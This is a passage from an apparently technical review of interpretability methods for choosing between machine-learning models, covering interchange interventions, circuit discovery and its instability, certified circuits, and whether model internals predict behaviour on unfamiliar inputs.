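| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
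|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Check both limits | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Distance from the midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Range as a single value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check limits fit much better. They are compatible, since the first is part of the second. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the algorithm that checks two limits still scored 0.71, which suggests that the model was using much the same mechanism and narrowly missing the answer.

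A rotation with nearly 17 million adjustable numbers could find a pattern that isn't there. When Wu and colleagues applied the method to an untrained model of the same size, it scored up to 69%, close to the 66% a program would get by always giving the most common answer. That score fell to zero when they changed the questions. In Alpaca, by contrast, a rotation learned on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on $2.51 to $5.51, and the two-limit account lost only a few points when the researchers added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False".

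Sutter and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on restricting the search to rotations or similarly simple maps. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. One experiment used the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A perfect score is therefore meaningless unless the researcher also reports what kind of map produced it and how well the same map does on an untrained model. Training still has a detectable effect, since simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match as it progressed.

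### Finding a circuit

Circuit discovery starts from a behaviour, rather than from a hypothesis as interchange interventions do, and searches for the subset of components and connections that produces it. Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges carry information between them.

To score an edge, they need a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. In the example with Mary and John, the corrupted sentence might use different names. They run the model on the clean sentence but replace the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted sentence. The edge's score is the change in the output:

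$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $M_e$ is the signal on edge $e$, $x$ and $x_{\text{corr}}$ are the clean and corrupted inputs, and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". If the preference is 3.0 normally and 1.2 after the replacement, the score is −1.8, and the edge matters a lot. If it only falls to 2.9, the edge probably doesn't belong in the circuit. Researchers average the scores over many pairs of inputs and keep the edges with the largest effects.

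Doing this exactly takes two runs of the model for every edge and input pair. Pythia-410m, a small language model, has 80,581 edges, so 1,000 input pairs would need about 161 million runs. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the scores at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted signals by the output's sensitivity to that signal. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes roughly in a straight line between the two signals. A popular refinement, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity over several points between them. A slower method, ACDC, tests edges one by one and discards each edge whose removal changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold.

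If the circuit still produces the behaviour when everything outside it carries corrupted signals, its connections are sufficient for that behaviour on those inputs. However, the result depends on how the test is done. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that changing the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Researchers also commonly restore all of a component's outgoing connections if even one of them belongs to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of one core circuit by 85 points compared with restoring only the selected connections.

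### How many circuits does a model have?

In a very small network, researchers can list every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. One such function is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different algorithms can compute it correctly on all four possible inputs. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first".

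In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing. A search that started from two candidate algorithms and looked for matching places in the network found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. All 159 passed the interchange test with a score of 1.

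The median number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, but nobody has explained why the problem of multiple interpretations should disappear in larger ones.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid explanations may be acceptable if a person only needs to predict or control the network, as is often the case when choosing a model. If every valid explanation of a candidate includes the hospital cue, it doesn't matter which one is right. But if only some include it, a researcher who stops at the first circuit won't discover that the explanations disagree.

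Larger models have too many circuits to list, but researchers can repeat the search and see how much the result changes. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG repeatedly on three small language models, drawing a new sample from the same set of examples each time. The average index was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Changing the method's settings could alter the circuit more. With one combination, the overlap with a typical circuit for the same task fell to 0.09.

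Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even when the researchers calculated edge scores exactly, the scores varied between inputs by about half their average size. With the faster estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. The two larger models, with about a billion parameters, were less stable than the smallest.

Seth and colleagues say that the same family of methods produces highly stable circuits across resamples. Their toolkit scores whole components or neurons, whereas Méloux, Portet and Peyrard compared individual connections, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports the critics' view of EAP-IG and proposes a replacement, CEAP, whose circuits overlap at least as much as EAP-IG's. It also finds that different prompt templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so part of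 the variation between datasets may reflect real differences in the circuits used.

### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, where a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C, and has to answer D. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with sequences built from rarer or more common words. Circuits for words of different frequency had different edges, which looked like evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently.

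Other tests suggested the opposite. Edges that appeared only in one frequency group's circuits improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. In the largest model, only about a quarter of the edges appeared in all three circuits extracted for the same group, yet those circuits worked equally well on one another's test data. In all but the smallest model, swapping activations between frequency groups made the output follow the source of the swapped activations at least 94% of the time.

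A test that can't detect differences would also produce this result, so the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The test detected that difference. The original circuits still weren't completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from common words scored only 72% on rare words, while circuits from rare words scored 92% on common words. The researchers attribute this gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

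Two runs of a circuit search on a single model can find circuits that share only 40% of their edges, so the same overlap between two candidate models doesn't show that they work differently. The same caution applies to scores computed from circuits to rank candidates. A better comparison would check whether the circuits make the same mistakes on the same inputs.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the instability by voting. For image classifiers, they delete each example from the dataset with a probability of 60%, run the discovery method on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if it appears in more than 95% of runs. Components that appear in fewer than 5% are rejected, and the rest are left undecided and also stay out of the final circuit.

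This comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions about included and excluded components stay the same for any dataset within $r$ changes of the original, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

With a voting threshold $\tau$ of 0.95 and a deletion probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of 0.6, the fraction is about 1.17, so $r$ is 1 and the guarantee covers a single change. Other settings cover more changes, up to 59 with large datasets.

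The certified circuits were smaller and seemed to do better. For 100 classes of ordinary photographs, they kept 34% of the components and were 95% accurate, while circuits from the usual method kept 70% and were 83% accurate. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full model was 7% accurate. This last comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%.

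A stable circuit can also rely on shortcuts. Anani and colleagues found that voting removed some incidental cues, such as the hands and wrists in pictures of digital watches. But random deletions barely change the share of cow photographs that include grass, so voting could keep components that detect grass every time.

### Features whose meaning depends on the data

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead study features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers then name each feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly.

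People name a feature based on the inputs they examined, so the name may not fit other inputs. The refusal feature that Lee and colleagues cite, for instance, didn't carry over from chats to web text. Similarly, a feature that seems to detect hospital tokens in one set of X-rays could respond to any bright object at the edge of the image in another. If removing the feature lowered accuracy, that would show that it mattered but not that its name was right.

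Model components can change roles in a similar way. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which an attention head that copies names carried entirely different internal signals for different prompt templates, though its overall job stayed the same. They suggest that circuits built from features could be less ambiguous than circuits built from whole components, but leave open whether feature circuits are any closer to unique. A developer should therefore check a feature's label on data from the setting where the model will be used.

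### What to require before rejecting a candidate

Suppose a researcher reports that network A, which detects pneumonia in X-rays, relies on the hospital each X-ray came from, and recommends the slightly less accurate network B. Before following that recommendation, the developer should ask for a replication, a matched control and a test of a prediction that could have failed.

To replicate the result, the researcher should repeat the analysis with resampled X-rays, another kind of ablation and different settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. But the copying experiments showed that the edges can change while the computation stays the same, so a consistent conclusion matters more than consistent edges. If swapping the hospital information changes A's diagnosis in nearly every repetition,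 the developer can probably accept a circuit whose edges vary.

A matched control applies the same procedure where the effect shouldn't appear. The researcher could swap a random part of A's activations of the same size, or run the analysis on an untrained copy. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar when they swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the markers. The developer also needs the same test on network B. If B's diagnoses change just as much, the finding gives no reason to prefer B.

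The researcher should write the prediction down before running the test. For example, swapping in hospital information from a Mount Sinai X-ray should raise A's pneumonia score for an NIH X-ray, and the reverse swap should lower it. In a harder version, called counterfactual simulation, the researcher uses an account of the mechanism to predict a model's answers to new inputs. For choosing between A and B, the most useful prediction is that A will lose its lead on X-rays from a third hospital. That prediction can fail, because Zech and colleagues' combined network probably used the hospital cue and still scored highest at Indiana.

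## Do a model's internals predict how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs?

A model's internals predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs to some extent. One group used a language model's activations to predict which of its answers would be wrong after a change to the prompt. Another used attention patterns to predict which of two rules a small network would follow on strings unlike any in its training data. They disagree about what makes a good predictor. The first group found that the best predictors were values the model uses to produce its answer, but the second found that some attention patterns predicted the network would follow a rule even though they worked against that rule.

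### Predicting whether one answer is correct

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had at least partly worked out how a language model gets the answer. They changed the prompts for each task in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without changing what the task required.

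| Task | Key internal value | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence with the name that isn't repeated | Position of the right name | Chinese names; a story followed by a question |
| Say whether a price lies between two limits | Results of the two limit checks | Another currency sign; typos |
| Name the country a city is in | The country | Japanese field labels; worked examples from one country only |
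| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the right option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" |
| Obey an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | A longer passage; a reworded request |

The drop in accuracy ranged from one point, for the longer Harry Potter passages, to 27 points, for the story version of the name task.

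Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the key value clearly enough for it to determine the answer in other prompts too. Suppose Llama reads "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Anna decided to give a book to" and answers "Ben". On the known account of this task, the model works out that the answer is the second name and then retrieves that name. The check has four steps:

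1. Take a sentence that Llama has already completed correctly, such as one where David gives a pen to Carla and the right answer, "Carla", is the first name.
2. Run Llama on that sentence, but replace the activations that hold the position with those from the sentence about Anna and Ben. This is an interchange intervention, as in the Alpaca experiment on prices.
3. See whether the answer changes from "Carla" to "David", the second name.
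4. Repeat this with other sentences that Llama completed correctly.

The score for the new input is the share of swaps that give the expected answer, which is interchange intervention accuracy for a single source. Averaging over many sentences makes the score depend less on irrelevant details, such as the school or the book.

The method can take the expected value from Llama's own answer, so it doesn't require the right answer to the new sentence. But it probably misses errors that Llama is confident about. If Llama firmly places a city in the wrong country, the swaps should carry that country over just as reliably, and the wrong answer will get a high score.

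Value probing takes less compute because it skips the swaps. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations that hold the key value, using only examples that Llama got right. The classifier predicts the value, such as a country, and its highest probability becomes the score. If it gives Peru a probability of 0.97, the model has probably computed the country cleanly. If it gives Peru 0.40 and Chile 0.35, the activations don't clearly indicate one country, and the answer deserves less trust.

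They compared these methods with two common alternatives. One is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own output. The other is a correctness probe, a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. Counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, which is useful when errors are rare.

### How well it worked

Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC, the same measure as the AUC for the pneumonia networks. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

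Counterfactual simulation performed best in 8 of the 10 changed conditions and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. These are the results for one condition from each task. The confidence column shows the best of four versions, and the probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt.

| Change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
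| Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Another currency sign | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Worked examples from one country | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Extra multiple-choice option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Reworded Harry Potter request | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

The correctness probe, which is supposed to catch errors, itself relied on a shortcut. On ordinary price questions it scored 0.955, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but a new currency sign lowered its score to 0.627. On the story version of the name task it scored 0.444, worse than guessing. A developer who chose between these methods on familiar prompts would have picked the probe for prices, then seen it do poorly when the currency sign changed.

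Confidence also became a worse predictor of correctness as the task got harder. In the country task, Huang and colleagues drew both worked examples from a single country and varied the country. With examples from Vietnam, Llama was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score had an AUC-ROC of 0.933. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72% and the AUC-ROC was 0.739. The AUC-ROC for counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries they tried.

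Using the model's internals helped least on the exam questions. On the ordinary version, the model's confidence predicted slightly better (0.810 against 0.785). Questions about international law and abstract algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so what is known about the internals covers only how the model picks an option, not how it works out the answer. On the reworded Harry Potter request, the internals predicted better than confidence, but by less than the margin of error.

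### What the method requires

Counterfactual simulation requires a known account of how the model does the task. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research. They argue that a partial account can be enough, and that automated tools may eventually propose accounts, but a developer with a new medical classifier has neither a partial account nor such a tool. The method also requires many extra runs for each answer, and the researchers didn't try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required.

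An account of a model's internals that fits familiar inputs may not fit unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reports that simplified versions of a model generally match it less well out of distribution. Some fail where the original succeeds, and others generalise better than it does. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a constructed example in which an account passes the causal tests on one set of inputs but makes a wrong prediction for an input outside that set. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids this problem by checking whether the account still holds for the new input and treating a failure as a warning.

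The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is rare in practice. Suppose a model is right on 960 of 1,000 inputs, and a developer sets a threshold that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The threshold then flags 32 wrong answers and 192 right ones, so one in seven flagged answers is wrong. The flags are still useful for deciding which answers a person should check first, but a flag is weak evidence that any particular answer is wrong.

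A good AUC-ROC for one model doesn't show that its scores can be compared with another model's, because AUC-ROC depends only on how the scores rank answers from the same model. If candidate A's scores average 0.9 and candidate B's average 0.8, the gap might just mean that the researchers located the key value more precisely in A.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies this method to another task, in which language models judge whether a program is correct. The same 16 examples receive each swap. The paper points out that a successful swap shows that a set of activations controls the model's verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

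### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Someone choosing between candidate models usually wants a prediction about the whole model rather than one answer. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to make such predictions for 270 small transformers. Each network took a string of up to 40 brackets and output true or false. The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and varying random seeds and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights).

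Two rules fitted the training data. Let $o(j)$ be the number of opening brackets among the first $j$ symbols, and $c(j)$ the number of closing ones. The counting rule answers true if the totals for the whole string of $n$ symbols are equal:

$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never get ahead:

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

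Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "()))". All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of this kind, so validation accuracy could not show which rule a network had learned. The string "())(" can:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

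The totals are equal, so the counting rule returns true. By position 3, two brackets have closed but only one has opened, so the nesting rule returns false. Li and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 strings of this type. Of the 270 networks, 66 returned true every time, as the counting rule does, and 28 returned false at least 90% of the time.

A third group, of eighteen one-layer networks, followed an unintended rule on unfamiliar strings: they answered true whenever the first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it would have got half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All 18 had trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network. This is a problem for rejecting candidates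 by mechanism, because a researcher could correctly identify the rule a network uses on the validation data and still not know which rule it will use elsewhere.

### Attention heads as a sign

Li and colleagues then looked for a sign of the nesting rule using only familiar strings. When an attention head collects information at the end of the string, it gives each symbol a weight. The researchers called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. In "())(", position 3 is the only violation.

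A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold puts its weights on all the violations on one side and its weights on all the other positions on the other. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 on the four symbols of "())(" would pass, since any threshold between 0.1 and 0.6 separates position 3, the only violation, from the rest. Weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would fail. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

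No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. For the 180 deeper networks, Li and colleagues predicted that a network would follow the rule if it had at least one hierarchical head. They counted a network as following the rule if it answered false on more than half of the unfamiliar strings, a fairly lenient threshold. Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 96% followed the rule, but the prediction missed 32% of the networks that followed it.

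Requiring a hierarchical head is an excellent filter for a developer who wants a nesting network and has fifty candidates, since losing a third of the good ones hardly matters. With only three candidates, the lack of such a head would be a poor reason to reject one.

They also compared predictors on networks held out of the analysis, using AUC-ROC to measure how well each predictor ranked networks from the nesting group above the rest.

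| Predictor | Held-out networks | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The attention statistics were simple measurements, such as the largest weight and how much weight fell near the end of the string, and they predicted behavior on unfamiliar inputs slightly better than the head that researchers had defined with the nesting rule in mind. The training settings (depth, width and weight decay) predicted it best when the held-out networks came from the same mix of settings, so a developer who had already trained and tested many similar networks could rely on the settings alone. But when Li and colleagues held out every network with a particular depth and weight decay, the settings were barely better than guessing, while the internal signs kept some of their predictive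 value.

### Turning statements into questions

The researchers repeated the study with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for the sentence "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

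The sign this time was a head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 networks had such a head. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.85.

Together, these figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67%, followed the main-auxiliary rule, so a developer who picked one at random would have been right about two times in three. Choosing a network with the head raises that only to about three in four. Checking for the head is more useful for ruling networks out, because only about 8 of the 20 without it followed the rule.

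### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether the hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in a network spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. If the hierarchical heads implement the rule, the network should then follow it less closely.

The outcome depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last symbol is itself a violation, and otherwise give more weight to non-violations. In "())(", the last symbol makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets equal, so it is not a violation. A violation-detecting head therefore attends to position 3, the only violation, while a sign-matching head attends to positions 1, 2 and 4.

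Flattening the attention made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less and networks with sign-matching heads follow it more, yet both types of head were about equally good signs that a network followed the rule. Flattening one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. In the question networks, ablating the heads changed almost nothing.

The reversal depends on which strings the researchers used to identify the heads. It appeared when they classified heads by their attention on unfamiliar strings. When they used familiar strings, the only kind a developer would have, ablating either type of head tended to reduce nesting behaviour. This may be because about a quarter of the sign-matching heads found on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones.

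Ablation on familiar data also poorly predicted what a component does on unfamiliar data. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

### Can both results be right?

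Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The sign-matching heads are a counterexample, at least in small networks. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper from the same group, had already used the bracket task to dispute the common view that intervention is the only basis for explaining a model's behaviour.

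Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares. Huang and colleagues compare answers from a single model. An activation that plays no part in producing an answer can match correctness on familiar prompts by coincidence, and the match can disappear when a prompt uses a new currency sign. Li and colleagues compare networks trained in similar ways. If the training that produces the nesting rule also tends to produce sign-matching heads as a by-product, the heads will predict the rule without helping to carry it out. Fever is similarly a fairly reliable sign of infection, but lowering it doesn't remove the infection.

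Huang and colleagues also found that a feature can cause an answer without being a good predictor. Swapping some early-layer activations had strong effects, but those activations were poor predictors of whether the answer would be right, probably because the model computes those values correctly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similar gap in language models. Several models' activations contained information about whether an answer was correct, but removing that information changed only 1.5% of their predictions. The paper acknowledges that the removal may have missed the right components, so this doesn't prove that the models don't use the information.

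### Without a known account

In both experiments, the researchers had the big advantage of knowing the task's structure and which rules or values to look for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested what happens without that advantage. They collected odd behaviour by language models, mostly from real user conversations, and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

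They then asked AI agents to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also use a tool that reads the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to describe activations in words, or a model trained to answer questions about them. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the conversation already showed both. The output of the tool that describes activations stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

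This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the agents could read activations but not change them, so they couldn't run counterfactual simulations. It does suggest that a developer can't expect much from running a general-purpose tool on a candidate and reading the output. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such outputs as only suggestive, but note that the tools had helped uncover behaviour that researchers planted by fine-tuning.

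Some internal measures correlate with poor generalisation but can't be calculated early enough to help with model selection. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, calculated how much each channel of an image classifier contributes to the score for a picture's true class, and how far that pattern drifts from the class's average in training. Correlations between this drift and the gap between training and test performance were mostly above 0.8. But calculating the drift requires test pictures and their correct labels, and anyone who has those can count the errors directly. The measure may still help to locate which part of a network has gone wrong.

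*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests prediction on much harder problems. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still be right when the organisers change the problem, for instance by using different side lengths for a triangle. In early trials with an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence 69%, both with wide margins of error. Guessing would give 50%. The Fields Model Initiative, which runs the competition, closed submissions on 25 October 2026 and has scheduled a workshop for 11 December.

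### A warning sign is not always the fault

A developer who cares only about reliability can reasonably use a predictive sign to choose between candidates, even if nobody knows what causes it. But the developer needs evidence that the sign works for similar models. The hierarchical head was a weaker sign for networks with unfamiliar training settings, and nobody has shown that it would work at all for a large language model. One way to check a sign is to train a batch of similar models, test them on available unfamiliar data, and see how often it predicted their behavior correctly.

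Repairing a candidate requires more than finding a feature that predicts its behavior. Sign-matching heads are associated with the nesting rule, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, flattening the attention in networks with these heads made the networks follow the rule more closely. A developer who flattened the heads to get a network that counts could therefore strengthen the rule they meant to remove. For this reason, Lee and colleagues want evidence that changing a feature has predictable effects before developers use it for repair.

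Legitimacy also requires causal evidence. Suppose a firm finds that models for screening job applicants usually favour men if they have a certain attention pattern. That is a good reason to test a model with the pattern more carefully, or to choose another if one is available. But it would take an intervention to show that this particular model uses the applicant's sex.

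## Does choosing models by mechanism make them more robust?

There isn't enough evidence yet to say. A simple test is to choose one model by its mechanism and another by validation accuracy from the same pool of candidates, then compare the two in deployment. Few researchers have done this. Most have calculated how well an internal score correlates with out-of-distribution accuracy across a whole pool, which is weaker evidence because a developer deploys only one model.

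Suppose a score puts the worst of 48 candidates first and the other 47 in exactly the right order. The worst candidate is 47 places too high, and each of the others is one place too low. The squared differences add up to 47² + 47 = 2,256, so the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2256}{48\,(48^2-1)} \approx 0.88.$$

Most people would call that a strong correlation, but a developer who took the top candidate would deploy the worst model in the pool.

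### Scoring candidates against a causal graph

Kyono and van der Schaar (2019), in *Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge*, came close to the direct test. Their method needs a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In their opening example, a network predicts a patient's breast density from oestrogen levels and genetic instability. They score each candidate network as follows:

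1. Run it on examples kept apart from the training and validation data.
2. In those examples, replace the true values of the target with the network's predictions.
3. Measure how badly the altered data fit the causal graph. Call this $f$.
4. Measure the network's ordinary prediction error, $h$, and combine the two:

$$r = \lambda f + h.$$

The candidate with the lowest $r$ wins, and $\lambda$ sets how much the graph counts.

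Kyono and van der Schaar delete the arrows that lead out of the target before they calculate $f$, so $f$ differs between candidates only in how much their predictions vary once the target's direct causes are fixed. In the numerical model from the first section, $Y$ has a cause $X_1$ and leaves a trace $X_2$. When $X_1$ is fixed, the predictions of a network that uses the cause don't vary, while those of a network that uses the trace have a variance of about 10. The network that uses the cause therefore scores better on $f$. The other scores better on $h$, with an error of 0.95 against 10, so the choice between them depends on $\lambda$.

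The score tests whether a network's predictions depend on the right variables. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't examine the mechanism directly. Used alone, $f$ would also favour a network that gives everyone the same answer, because that answer never varies.

For the breast-density example, the researchers trained 100 networks with identical settings on simulated patients and tested them on nine altered versions of the data. Validation error barely predicted error on the altered data, and the combined score predicted it noticeably better. They then repeated this with random graphs of 4 to 64 variables. Each time, they compared the ten networks with the lowest validation-style error to the ten with the best combined score. The second group had lower error on the altered data.

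They made the same comparison on four public datasets about abalone, bicycle hire, exam results and powerlifting. In each, they held out the records with the highest or lowest 20% of values of one variable for the final test. They also used records of 46,817 heart-failure patients from 30 studies, training on one study and testing on the rest. Selecting by the causal score gave better networks on all four public datasets, and they report an improvement on the heart-failure records too.

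The method depends on having the right graph. An incomplete graph still helped, but when the researchers added or reversed arrows into the target, the selected networks got worse as the graph differed more from the true one. Nobody knew the full graph for the real datasets, so an algorithm learned the missing arrows from the data. For the public datasets, the algorithm used all the data, apparently including the extreme values reserved for the test, so information about the test conditions may have influenced which networks were selected.

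Some evidence also contradicts the premise that causes are a safer basis for prediction. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) reports that predictors using all available features were more accurate than those using only causal features, both in familiar domains and in new ones, "without exception". The causal predictors also didn't lose less accuracy when the domain changed. That study compared sets of features, whereas Kyono and van der Schaar compared networks with the same inputs, so the results don't strictly conflict. But the 2024 results suggest that traces often remain predictive when the setting changes. In the numerical model, the variance of the noise on the trace would have to grow from 1 to about 11 before the cause became the better predictor.

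A causal graph may be most useful where ordinary validation is impossible. *Selecting Treatment Effects Models for Domain Adaptation Using Causal Knowledge* (Kyono, Bica and colleagues, 2021) studies models that estimate how much a treatment would help a particular patient. Developers have no right answers to check these estimates against, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

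### Deep and shallow layers

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the internals of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. Its score, Dependency Depth Bias, compares how much a model relies on its later layers and its earlier ones. The idea is that early layers tend to respond to surface details, such as texture, and later ones to more abstract properties that should stay the same when the style or camera changes.

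They first run circuit discovery, which gives every connection a weight according to how much the output would change without it. They then add up the weights of the connections from deep layers and from shallow layers:

$$\text{DDB} = \log\frac{\sum_{\text{deep}} \text{weight}}{\sum_{\text{shallow}} \text{weight}}.$$

If the deep connections total 12 and the shallow ones 3, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If the totals are reversed, the score is about −1.4. The main version counts only connections that lead to the model's output. The setting $\tau$ determines which layers count as deep or shallow.

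The candidates came from six starting points, one with random weights and five with different kinds of pretraining. With different training settings, that made up to 144 models for each task. Peng and colleagues trained each model on one domain and tested it on others. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, along with Beery's camera-trap pictures and the Camelyon17 cancer images. Averaging the results for the individual tasks in *Inside-Out* gives these rank correlations with out-of-distribution performance:

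| Dataset | Tasks | Dependency Depth Bias | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 12 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Camera traps | 12 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

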